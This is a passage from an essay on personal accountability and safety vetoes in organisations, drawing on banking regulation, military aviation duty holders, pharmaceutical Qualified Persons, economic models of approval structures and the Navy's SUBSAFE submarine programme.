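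In 2018, in the regime's first prominent penalty, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. That case had little to do with oversight, but one at TSB, a high-street bank, comes closer to a safety decision. In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform, and many of them then could not use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's dealings with the supplier that had built the platform and would run it. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of its letter only described what its subcontractors expected to finish in time. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly. The regulators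 had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

The Abarca case is a fair example of what an owner must do to meet the "reasonable steps" standard. Abarca had a letter from the people who knew the system best, and the PRA expected him to notice what it left out. The case also took five years, by which time any lesson for other banks' computer projects was somewhat out of date.

The government and both regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) argues that ten years of experience show that several legal requirements add paperwork without improving governance or conduct. Modest rule changes took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October, the regulators proposed larger changes, which depend on a bill the government introduced in May. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) gives 22 January 2027 as the deadline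 for responses, and the regulators intend to bring in final rules in the second half of that year.

The biggest change would abolish the annual certification of staff below the senior managers. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA puts the regime's compliance costs at £434.5 million a year and expects the proposals to cut them by about 53%. Firms would still have to keep every Statement of Responsibilities up to date, but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators. For some posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, a firm would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Holders of those posts would owe the same duty of responsibility as before, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms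 Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that lighter vetting could let in unsuitable people.

The FCA would also remove two catch-all posts. According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026), the regulators think firms have overused these posts, increasing the number of senior managers. Firms would have to reassign the posts' duties to other people on their responsibilities map, and a careless firm could leave a duty without an owner. Otherwise the reform keeps the named owner, with less vetting and paperwork.

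### Duty holders after the Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

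Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, a set of documents that should have identified the aircraft's hazards and shown that each was under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. The project team had given its part of the work to a relatively junior person without proper supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. Nearly everyone assumed that the aircraft must be safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

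Each of the three organisations could feel reassured by the involvement of the other two, like the guards in Sagan's account of redundancy. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem higher up, where years of cuts and reorganisation had spread responsibility for airworthiness across so many teams and committees that it was hard to say who was in charge of it.

The ministry already gave certain officers formal letters making them responsible for airworthiness, and the leader of the Nimrod project team held one. He also had many other duties, including saving money, and he delegated the safety case to more junior staff. Haddon-Cave was able to work out who had done what, and criticised ten individuals by name across the three organisations, but only through a long inquiry after the crash.

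In 2010 the ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which introduced a chain of duty holders at three levels. A delivery duty holder typically commands a station or force, an operating duty holder is a more senior commander, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. They must keep that risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal standard which means that any further reduction would take grossly more money or effort than it was worth. A duty holder who can't achieve this must limit or stop the flying, or refer the risk to the next level up, where a duty holder with more money and authority must either fix it or accept it in their own name.

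Passing a risk upwards in writing is the most valuable part of the scheme. A duty holder has to sign for a risk while the aircraft are still flying, whereas a bank's senior manager mostly explains decisions after something has gone wrong. The duty holder is also the commander who wants the aircraft in the air, so they can't treat safety as another department's concern.

The engineers who look after an aircraft type's design and airworthiness mostly work in the ministry's equipment organisation, outside the duty holder's command. Duty holders therefore depend on advice from people whose priorities and budgets they do not set, which is a milder form of a weakness in the old system. Accident figures are little help in judging the scheme, because crashes are rare and the fleet changed at the same time, with the RAF retiring its last Nimrods in 2011.

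### A signature for every batch of medicine

A European Qualified Person is responsible for a much smaller decision and makes it far more often. Under EU Directive 2001/83, any company that manufactures medicines must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. This person must have a relevant scientific degree, usually in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, and practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the medicine's licence require. The company must keep the register for at least five years and show it to inspectors on request. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they begin proceedings against that person for failing in their duties.

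A Qualified Person can't personally watch every step in making a tablet, particularly when the active ingredient comes from another continent, so EU manufacturing guidance lets them rely on colleagues, audits and confirmations from other Qualified Persons, provided they have good reason to think the underlying quality system works. The PRA applied a similar standard to Abarca.

The Qualified Person's role is probably the tidiest form of personal accountability in any industry, largely because of the kind of decision it involves. The Qualified Person compares one batch with a written specification and can hold a doubtful batch in the warehouse without closing the company. The head of bikes has no specification that settles whether three warm battery packs in 400 are acceptable.

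Relying on the specification also limits what a Qualified Person can catch. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan, because the ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contamination seems to have started after the manufacturer changed its process in 2012. Routine tests did not look for NDMA, so Qualified Persons had certified the medicines for years, and were right to do so based on the paperwork.

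### The airline executive and the safety staff

At airlines, the accountable executive, often the chief executive, owns safety with support from an independent safety function. Clark and colleagues think the members of that function should have respect and influence.

Guidance differs on how the safety manager's advice should reach the accountable executive. Australian guidance allows the safety officer to report to either the chief pilot or the chief executive, and recommends the chief executive. The UN aviation body's manual routes most communication through committees, with a "backdoor" to the accountable executive for rare use. Committees may soften bad news before it reaches the executive, even though that is the news the executive most needs to hear in full.

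The small airline survey by Clark and colleagues also suggests that it is easier to write down safety responsibilities than to carry them out. All nine airlines had formal statements of who was responsible for what, but only three claimed to have a programme for managing risk, and none of those programmes seemed to be fully working.

### What the evaluations found

Safety leaders in several industries told HSSIB that organisations can manage safety effectively only with a clear framework of accountability. This is an opinion based on experience, but there is evidence from banking that is closer to measurement.

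For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, interviewed practitioners and surveyed its own supervisors. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of supervisors had found it helpful in holding individuals to account. The PRA warns that a survey of regulated firms by their regulator needs careful reading. A bank gains nothing by telling its supervisor that a flagship policy has made no difference. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms. Low coverage matters less when the sample is balanced, and the bigger problem seems to be that the regulator was asking the questions.

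The PRA also cites an independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, and 66% did in 2019. This is better evidence, because the staff were judging their bosses instead of themselves. But the mix of employees in the survey changed over those years, and there was no comparison group of banks without the regime. Firms also reported nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's variable pay. These data are less encouraging, because the PRA could not tell whether the regime had added anything to pay rules already in force.

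A later interview study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Journal of Banking Regulation, 2025), was less positive. Participants agreed that documentation and accountability had improved but disagreed about whether culture had. They were not very concerned about the lack of enforcement, apart from the signal it sends.

Australia introduced a similar law, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for large banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. Each senior executive and director has a written statement of what they answer for, and the regime discourages joint accountability. Banks must hold back part of their variable pay for four years, so that the board can cut it if a failure comes to light. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied the regime's effects through a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations in *Does executive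 accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* The interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance, and 18 of them were accountable persons under the law (Sheedy, *Risk Governance*).

Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more actively and carefully as a result. Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR* reports that 65% of respondents saw their organisation's culture improve. Accountable executives said they spent more time checking the things they answered for. Many found that drawing up the statements was useful in itself, because it forced colleagues to discuss areas that nobody clearly owned. Technology and data were the hardest to assign, since every part of a bank depends on them. The battery pack would be hard to assign for the same reason.

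Two other findings bear on the worry that a single owner will stop listening. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports less groupthink in committees, where members now knew that individuals would answer for decisions. It also reports that senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often. The researchers had expected more stress but found little of it. The most common complaint was the time it took to document reasonable steps.

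The study relies on what people said about their own organisations, and many of the interviewees worked in functions that had gained influence from the law. It also has no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of other events. A public inquiry into banking misconduct was under way at around the same time, and an anti-money-laundering scandal at the bank Westpac frightened its competitors into reviewing their own controls. Canestrari-Soh thinks the law amplified the banks' response to such scandals and that the effect might fade as people forget them. The regulator had not yet brought any enforcement action under the law. The government has since replaced it with the Financial Accountability Regime, which also covers insurers and pension funds.

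The British and Australian evidence makes it fairly likely that naming owners changes how senior managers spend their time. Whether it prevents failures is still unknown, because none of these studies measured failures.

### Judging the decision or the result

Sheedy explains the Australian findings by suggesting that people think more slowly and carefully when they expect to justify themselves. She draws on *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, but the review found that only some kinds of accountability make people think better. The person has to know that they will answer for a decision before they form an opinion. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask and care about accuracy. It should also be more interested in how the person decided than in how things turned out, and the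 person should not know its views.

People who know what their audience wants tend to favour it, so if the chief executive has made clear that the bikes must ship by spring, the head of bikes will find reasons to ship them. People who have already committed to a choice spend their effort defending it. People who must explain their reasoning to a competent audience whose views they don't know have good reason to look for flaws in it first, because the audience will look for them too.

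Judging people only by results encourages them to stick with a failing choice. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested this in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Their participants chose a product to receive a company's marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be evaluated on how they had decided put less into the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. If only success counts, admitting that the first choice was wrong guarantees a bad mark, so spending more is the last chance to be proved right.

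Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a safety decision was good. Suppose 1,000 careful owners each run a 1% risk of a battery fire and 1,000 careless owners each run a 5% risk. About 10 careful owners and 50 careless ones will have fires. A board that punishes every owner who has a fire will punish those 10 careful owners and leave about 950 careless ones unpunished.

Later research complicates the case for judging the process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time, but the method group shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters, though, had a steady supply of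 questions and soon learned whether they had been right. An airline executive or a head of bikes may go a whole career without a serious accident, and so has little to learn from except the quality of the decisions. Outcome targets are easier to defend for frequent results, such as faults found in testing.

The legal test of reasonable steps is about the process, but investigators usually apply it after a bad outcome, and knowing the outcome makes warning signs easier to see. A board could correct for some of this by reviewing a few releases that went well.

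### The case against a single owner

The first objection people raise is that an organisation can scapegoat the named owner, dismissing that person without changing the budget or deadline that caused the problem. Canestrari-Soh writes that part of the purpose of the Australian law was to allow "heads on sticks". The law firm Mallesons concedes in *The heightened focus on accountability and consequence management* that consequences are much harder to apply for a breakdown in a large organisation when no individual has clearly failed.

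Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined over TSB's failed IT migration, although the board had approved it. Defenders of the system can answer that his written duties included supervising the supplier and that he had accepted them. A written scope also protects people lower down, because without one the blame tends to fall on whoever last touched the equipment. This defence works for senior people with real choices but works badly when a company gives the title to somebody junior. That is a good reason to let a proposed owner refuse the post or set out in writing what they would need to accept it.

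Owners may also decide defensively. The head of bikes could hold every release that has a single odd test result, or commission reports mainly to have them on file later. *SMCR*, from the banking trade body UK Finance, reports complaints that the British regime had bred complexity and a focus on recording decisions at the expense of culture. Freshfields' *UK Finance report on the impact of the Senior Managers and Certification* adds that the regime made the industry more risk-averse, which it finds unsurprising given the events that led to the regime. Some extra caution was intended, and the fear that nobody would take the jobs looks overstated, since interviewees for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) did not support reports of candidates demanding "danger money". Still, defensive delay will carry little risk for the owner until the forum asks about false stops as well.

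I find the objection about control harder to answer than either of these. A duty holder depends on engineers in another organisation, and a bank's head of operations depends on suppliers. Giving the job to someone more senior, such as a chief executive, solves the problem of authority, because they can move money and people. But they are further from the people who understand the risk, as NASA's senior launch officials were before Challenger.

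The military addresses this by assigning owners at several levels and requiring each to report the risks they cannot control to the level above, in writing. This helps if the person below recognises the risk and is willing to report it. Naming one owner can also lead everyone else to stop worrying, or to keep doubts to themselves because the decision is not theirs. The Australian interviews suggest the opposite effect, since executives asked their risk staff for more advice once they knew they would answer for the result. But they could choose whose advice to take, and could still ignore it.

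## What a veto does to decisions

A veto means the owner can no longer ignore advice. If the head of safety can reject the charging software, it needs two approvals instead of one. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, mostly for investment projects, and their models can be used to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of a second approval.

### Adding a second approval

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme ways of running an organisation. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, even if another reviewer has already rejected the project. A safety veto moves a company towards a hierarchy, but the company is closer to a polyarchy if engineers can take a rejected product to a more sympathetic manager.

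Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe products and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve a product, an unsafe product goes out only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe product gets past both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the company wrongly stops the other 19%.

| Rule | Unsafe products released | Safe products stopped |
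|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The last row comes from the committee formula in Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). If each of n reviewers approves with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j) for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. With these numbers, requiring two approvals out of three makes both errors less likely than with a single reviewer, because three people's judgements contain more evidence than one person's, but every product needs three reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) credits Christensen and Knudsen with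 showing that intermediate structures can reach combinations of errors that neither extreme can, but have to consult more people.

Whether a second veto is worth having depends on how common unsafe products are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 of 1,000 products are unsafe, the second reviewer stops 16 more unsafe products but also 81 more safe ones. The second veto is therefore worth having only if releasing an unsafe product does more than about five times as much harm as stopping a safe one. A third reviewer stops about three more unsafe products and 73 more safe ones, which raises the required ratio to about 23. If 500 of the 1,000 products were unsafe, the second veto would be worth having even if releasing an unsafe product did only 0.6 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that committees should require more approvals when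 the proposals they receive are worse.

A fire in somebody's garage is probably far more than five times as bad as losing four weeks of spring sales, so a second approval looks easy to justify at the battery company. A third approval is harder to justify, especially if the delay also leaves cyclists with motors that cut out in traffic.

Reviews also take time. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer looks only at what the first has approved, which saves work but means the reviews must happen one after another. A committee whose members all review at once does more work but finishes sooner. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that delay hurts hierarchies more than the other structures they compared.

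There is some evidence that real organisations behave as these models predict. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and found that the way a fund made decisions affected both how often it bought bad shares and how often it missed good ones. Funds are convenient to study because anyone can look up how a rejected share performed later, whereas most false stops go unnoticed. The study doesn't show how large the effects would be in safety reviews.

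### Reviewers who read the same report

Two reviewers release 4% of unsafe products only if both stay as careful as they would be alone. If each relaxes and misses half of the unsafe products, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% get through, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The pair would still wrongly stop 19% of safe products if they rejected those as readily as before. Two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer once each misses more than about 45% of unsafe products, and the people who checked circuit boards after a robot had checked them relaxed less than that.

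Shared evidence is probably a bigger problem than relaxation. The head of bikes and the head of safety read the same report on 400 battery packs. If the test room was cooler than a garage in August, the report will mislead both of them.

The size of the problem depends on the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Assuming for simplicity that the correlation is the same for safe and unsafe products, the two errors are:

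false releases = 4% + 16% × ρ

false stops = 19% − 9% × ρ

When ρ is 0.5, the company releases 12% of unsafe products and stops 14.5% of safe ones. When ρ is 1, the figures are 20% and 10%, the same as for one reviewer, so the second signature only adds delay. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) addresses the same problem for panels of AI models, whose errors can also be correlated.

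Extra reviewers can't catch faults that the test did not reveal. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe products, and half of those misses happen because the test did not reveal the fault. Then 10% of unsafe products look fine to anybody who reads the results. With two reviewers, the company would release about 11% of unsafe products, and with ten it would still release 10%. It would do better to pay for one different test than for eight more reviewers.

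Reviewers can also influence each other. If one in ten of a company's products is unsafe and the error rates above apply, a product that one reviewer doubts has a 47% chance of being unsafe. If that reviewer then learns that an equally competent colleague has approved it, the chance falls to about 16%, so it may be reasonable to stay quiet and approve it too. The next reviewer sees two approvals and has even more reason to do the same. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow earlier decisions instead of their own information. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), an organisation can prevent wrong cascades by controlling who reports to whom, provided it can easily stop reviewers from talking to each other first. A simpler precaution is to have each reviewer write down a verdict before seeing anyone else's, which the nurses in the double-checking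 study almost never did.

### When leaders overrule

So far we have assumed that leaders uphold every veto. Suppose instead that one reviewer catches 80 of 100 unsafe products and leaders overrule 30% of those correct vetoes. Leaders then release 24 unsafe products on top of the 20 the reviewer missed, so false releases rise from 20% to 44% of unsafe products. In general, if the reviewer misses a share m of unsafe products and leaders overrule a share r of the correct vetoes, the share falsely released is m + r(1 − m).

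Adding reviewers does little to make up for overruled vetoes. Two independent reviewers catch 96 of the 100 unsafe products, but if leaders overrule 30% of their vetoes, about 33 still go out. A single reviewer whose vetoes stand would let through only 20.

Someone should be able to overrule a safety office, because most of its vetoes can be mistaken even if it judges most safe products and most unsafe ones correctly. Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 products are unsafe. The reviewer correctly vetoes 80 of these and wrongly vetoes 90 of the 900 safe ones, so more than half of the vetoes are mistaken. This can happen with any imperfect check when the danger is rare.

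Overruling 30% of these vetoes at random would release 24 unsafe products and 27 safe ones, which makes sense only if a false stop is nearly as bad as a false release. Leaders who can tell good vetoes from bad ones do much better. If they overrule 5% of the correct vetoes and half of the mistaken ones, they release four unsafe products and 45 safe ones. This is worthwhile if a false release is less than about 11 times as bad as a false stop.

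To tell the difference, leaders usually need to know something that the reviewer does not. The battery company's safety team tests for heat and may never see the reports of motors cutting out. A chief executive who sees both could reasonably conclude that a four-week delay would injure more cyclists than it protected. The chief executive may also have just heard the cell supplier admit to a bad batch. A chief executive who has only the same test report and a sales forecast knows no more than the head of safety about whether the packs will burn. They may still be entitled to accept more risk, but should say so. A company could require anyone who overrules a veto to write down the fact that changed the decision.

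Even leaders with good judgement may do better to overrule rarely, because product teams plan around what they expect leaders to do. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, makes a similar argument about public enterprises that overspend. A government that weighs costs and benefits afresh will often finish an over-budget project, because only the remaining cost matters. The enterprise can foresee this, so it has little reason to control its costs. When costs overrun, Tirole's solution is to let a finance ministry that cares mainly about the budget decide whether to continue.

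The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose a casing that contains battery fires costs €1 million to include in the original design but €3 million to add just before launch, and the company values the harm it would prevent at €2 million. A chief executive who weighs costs and benefits just before launch will ship without the casing. The bike team, expecting this, won't spend the €1 million at the start. If a safety office will refuse to approve the bike without the casing, however late it is, the team has a good reason to design the casing early. Tirole adds that a prime minister who routinely took over the ministers' decisions would undo the benefit of separating them. A chief executive who overruled the safety office whenever a change cost more than it was worth would do the same. But an office with a firm veto will sometimes insist on a €3 million change that is worth only €2 million.

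### A veto without the facts

A safety office can have an unquestioned right to refuse and still have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project. Neither knows at first which projects are good, but both can put effort into finding out. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favourite project, even if that means overruling the subordinate. Otherwise she accepts what the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore gets their way with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss finds out 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the boss's choice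 prevails in 10% of cases and the subordinate's in 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act.

A safety office with a veto is like the boss, and the bike team, which wrote the software, is like the subordinate. If the office has no laboratory or engineers of its own and relies on the team's summary, it can refuse the release but will seldom have grounds to, so in practice it approves whatever the team sends.

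Aghion and Tirole show that bosses lose real authority when they have too many subordinates to watch or too little time. If a product will soon be obsolete, the boss stops investigating and approves it sooner. They also suggest that subordinates might propose a project late if they expect the boss to dislike it, to leave less time for questions, although the boss could treat the lateness as a warning. A safety office that first hears of the charging software a week before the shops want it should probably be suspicious.

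The right to refuse can also lead teams to tell the office less. In the model, the subordinate may know something at the outset that would make the boss's investigation easier, and must decide whether to share it. Let β be the share of their ideal outcome that the subordinate can expect if the boss picks the project. When the boss has the final say, the subordinate gains from helping only if β is greater than e, the subordinate's own chance of learning the facts. A bike team that learns the facts 90% of the time, but expects to get only half of what it wants from a well-informed safety office, does better to keep quiet. If the team could ignore the office's advice, it would have nothing to lose by sharing what it knew. This is an argument for the airline arrangement, in which the safety manager advises but cannot veto. However, Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides want much the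 same thing, a boss with the final say may be told more than one without it.

An uninformed office still has one good option, which Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote. If the boss knows that one of the possible projects would do real harm, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. This works only if she can check the evidence herself. The battery company would hold the software until the bike team showed why the three packs ran hot, rather than release it unless the safety team could prove that the software was to blame. The office must then be able to understand the evidence, but does not have to gather all of it. It also needs a chief executive willing to accept the delay.

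The head of safety is in turn the chief executive's subordinate, and in the model, subordinates put less effort into finding things out when they expect the boss to overrule them. Suppose leaders overrule 30% of vetoes, and the reviewer who caught 80% of unsafe products responds by catching 30% fewer. The reviewer now catches 56%, and only 70% of those vetoes stand, so about 39% of unsafe products stay off the market and 61% are released, compared with 44% if the reviewer's effort had not changed. The size of that drop in effort is a guess, but a company that measures only the direct effect of overruling will underestimate the damage. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can limit this damage by building a reputation for intervening only when the matter is important.

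### One executive with both goals

The battery company could avoid these conflicts by making the head of bikes responsible for both safety and sales, with targets for each. One person could then weigh the two. Tirole gives an argument against this in *The Internal Organization of Government*, based on ideas he was developing with Mathias Dewatripont that later appeared in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999).

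Tirole begins with the courtroom, where nobody expects the defence lawyer or the prosecutor to be impartial. His model has two opposing policies and a compromise between them. The battery company, for example, could release the software to everyone, hold it for four weeks, or compromise by trying it on 200 bikes. One search might find evidence for releasing it, such as crashes caused by motors that cut out, while a separate search might find evidence for holding it, such as proof that the software overheats the packs. If only one search succeeds, the company follows that evidence. If both succeed or both fail, it compromises.

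Suppose each search has a 60% chance of success, and the company can see which policy wins but cannot judge how thorough the investigation was. It therefore pays one neutral investigator a bonus if the evidence settles the matter either way, and nothing for a compromise. An investigator who makes only one search has a 60% chance of the bonus. One who makes both searches gets the bonus only if exactly one succeeds, which has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance. The second search means more work for a smaller chance of reward, so the investigator won't do it, however large the bonus. The same is true whenever each search is more likely than not to succeed.

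Two advocates can solve this. One looks only for reasons to release and the other only for reasons to hold, and each earns a bonus when their side wins. Each has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of the bonus, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search.

An executive with both safety and product targets is usually in a worse position than this neutral investigator, because sales are much easier to measure than fires that never happened. The executive will tend to look first for reasons to ship, and stop after finding some. Raising the safety bonus to match the sales bonus doesn't solve the problem, since the neutral investigator had equal rewards for both answers and still made only one search.

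The argument for splitting the job between two people depends on the company being unable to reward the investigation itself. Tirole points out that if the company could pay for each piece of evidence, one person would do as well as two. The argument is therefore weaker when a board questions executives closely about how they investigated and cares about the answer.

But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a strong reason to hide it. The company may then compromise too often, because one side is hiding evidence and the other has found none. A single investigator who finds evidence for both sides is tempted to hide one side's to look decisive. Tirole also assumes that somebody weighs the evidence fairly once it is presented. At the battery company this would be the chief executive, who has promised investors a spring launch and so would be a poor judge.

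Other economists have found limits to the benefits of several advisers. Robert Dur shows that competition between political advisers can make them less willing to produce information. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult an adviser with similar views and a more biased one. The like-minded adviser's information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, while the more biased adviser's information is independent or better. Making the biased adviser even more biased can lead the leader to drop the like-minded one. A safety team that dislikes every launch can therefore still be useful if it runs its own tests.

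### Counting vetoes

Counting a safety office's vetoes can be a misleading way to judge it. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of how often bosses overrule their subordinates must allow for self-censorship, because people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected. Similarly, a safety office may not bother to veto a product if it expects the chief executive to release it anyway.

Two hypothetical companies each plan 100 products, 20 of them unsafe as first designed. At the first company, engineers consult the safety office early and fix 18 of the designs, and the office vetoes the other two. At the second, all 20 reach the final review unchanged. The safety staff there fear the chief executive, so they veto the two worst and approve the rest. Both companies record two vetoes, but the first releases no unsafe products and the second releases 18.

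A high number of vetoes is also hard to interpret. The office may be catching real dangers or stopping safe products, or product teams may be sending in unfinished work because they rely on the office to find the faults. Formal stops can also have little effect if people routinely lift them, as Mulloy did before the Challenger disaster.

A long period with no vetoes is informative. A reviewer who wrongly stops 10% of safe products would veto about 100 out of 1,000 even if all of them were safe. If that reviewer has never vetoed anything, they must have had doubts that did not lead to a veto. They may have settled those doubts informally with the product team months before the review, or kept them quiet.

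To find out whether a safety office is influential or afraid to use its veto, somebody has to look at what happened before the formal decision. Changes to early designs after the office commented on them suggest influence. Objections that staff drafted and then withdrew without new evidence suggest fear, as do former heads of safety who lost their jobs soon after using the veto. A company can also slip a few products with known faults into the review and count how many the office catches. This would show whether the reviewers can recognise a danger, but not whether they would delay a launch because of it.

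## Safety offices with the power to stop: submarines and spacecraft

People who want a central safety office with a veto often point to American submarines, where engineers outside the programme have for decades been able to refuse approval. NASA tried to copy the arrangement after it lost a second space shuttle in 2003. Its version was publicly tested in 2024, when thrusters failed on a capsule travelling to the International Space Station.

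### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best account of why. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were below standard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. One or more probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes needed to empty the ballast tanks.

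The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides the work between three groups at the Navy's engineering headquarters.

| Group | What it decides | What it cannot do alone |
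|---|---|---|
| Programme managers | Cost, schedule and the running of their submarine programmes | Waive a technical requirement |
| Technical authority | Technical standards and any exceptions to them | Certify a submarine |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Whether yards and offices have followed the requirements, which it checks by audit | Change a technical standard |

A submarine goes through the following steps before it can operate freely:

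1. The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the contract or work package. They cover design, materials, fabrication and testing.
2. Workers record each job and sign for it. The Navy calls these records, which include weld forms and pressure-test results, objective quality evidence, and keeps them for the life of the submarine.
3. The yard states formally that it has complied, and so does the Navy office that supervises the yard.
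4. Auditors examine a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
5. The programme manager presents the complete file to a senior certifying official and vouches for the submarine's condition. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office attend and must agree. Any of them can halt the process until somebody resolves the problem.
6. The submarine goes on sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before lifting the remaining restrictions.

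A job without a record does not count, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. After certification, anyone who opens up a system must still sign for the work and show that they have restored it, and crews and yards inspect critical parts at fixed intervals.

Certain engineers in the technical authority hold a warrant, a written grant of authority over one technical area, and only they can waive a standard in that area. Before they do, they must identify the risk and discuss it with the programme managers and the safety office. A submarine programme manager who is running late therefore cannot lift a safety constraint alone, as Lawrence Mulloy did before the Challenger accident. The programme manager still has to vouch for the submarine, so the Navy has a named owner as well as two offices that can refuse approval.

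The safety office was independent of the programme managers, but its staff still worked for somebody who wanted submarines at sea. In 2003 the office was part of the directorate whose head certifies submarines when they come out of a major overhaul.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by 2026, but it has lost one at sea. USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy had postponed some of its SUBSAFE work to get the submarine back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still in dispute, though Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented it.

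This is far too large a change to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain most of it. Many of the 16 were primitive boats from the years before the Second World War. Only three were lost between that war and the start of the programme, and two of those losses had little to do with SUBSAFE's purpose, since Cochino sank after battery explosions in 1949 and Stickleback after a collision in 1958. Thresher is the only other loss from that period. Even if the programme had achieved nothing, a single loss at a random moment between 1945 and 2026 would have had a 22% chance of falling in the 18 years before SUBSAFE.

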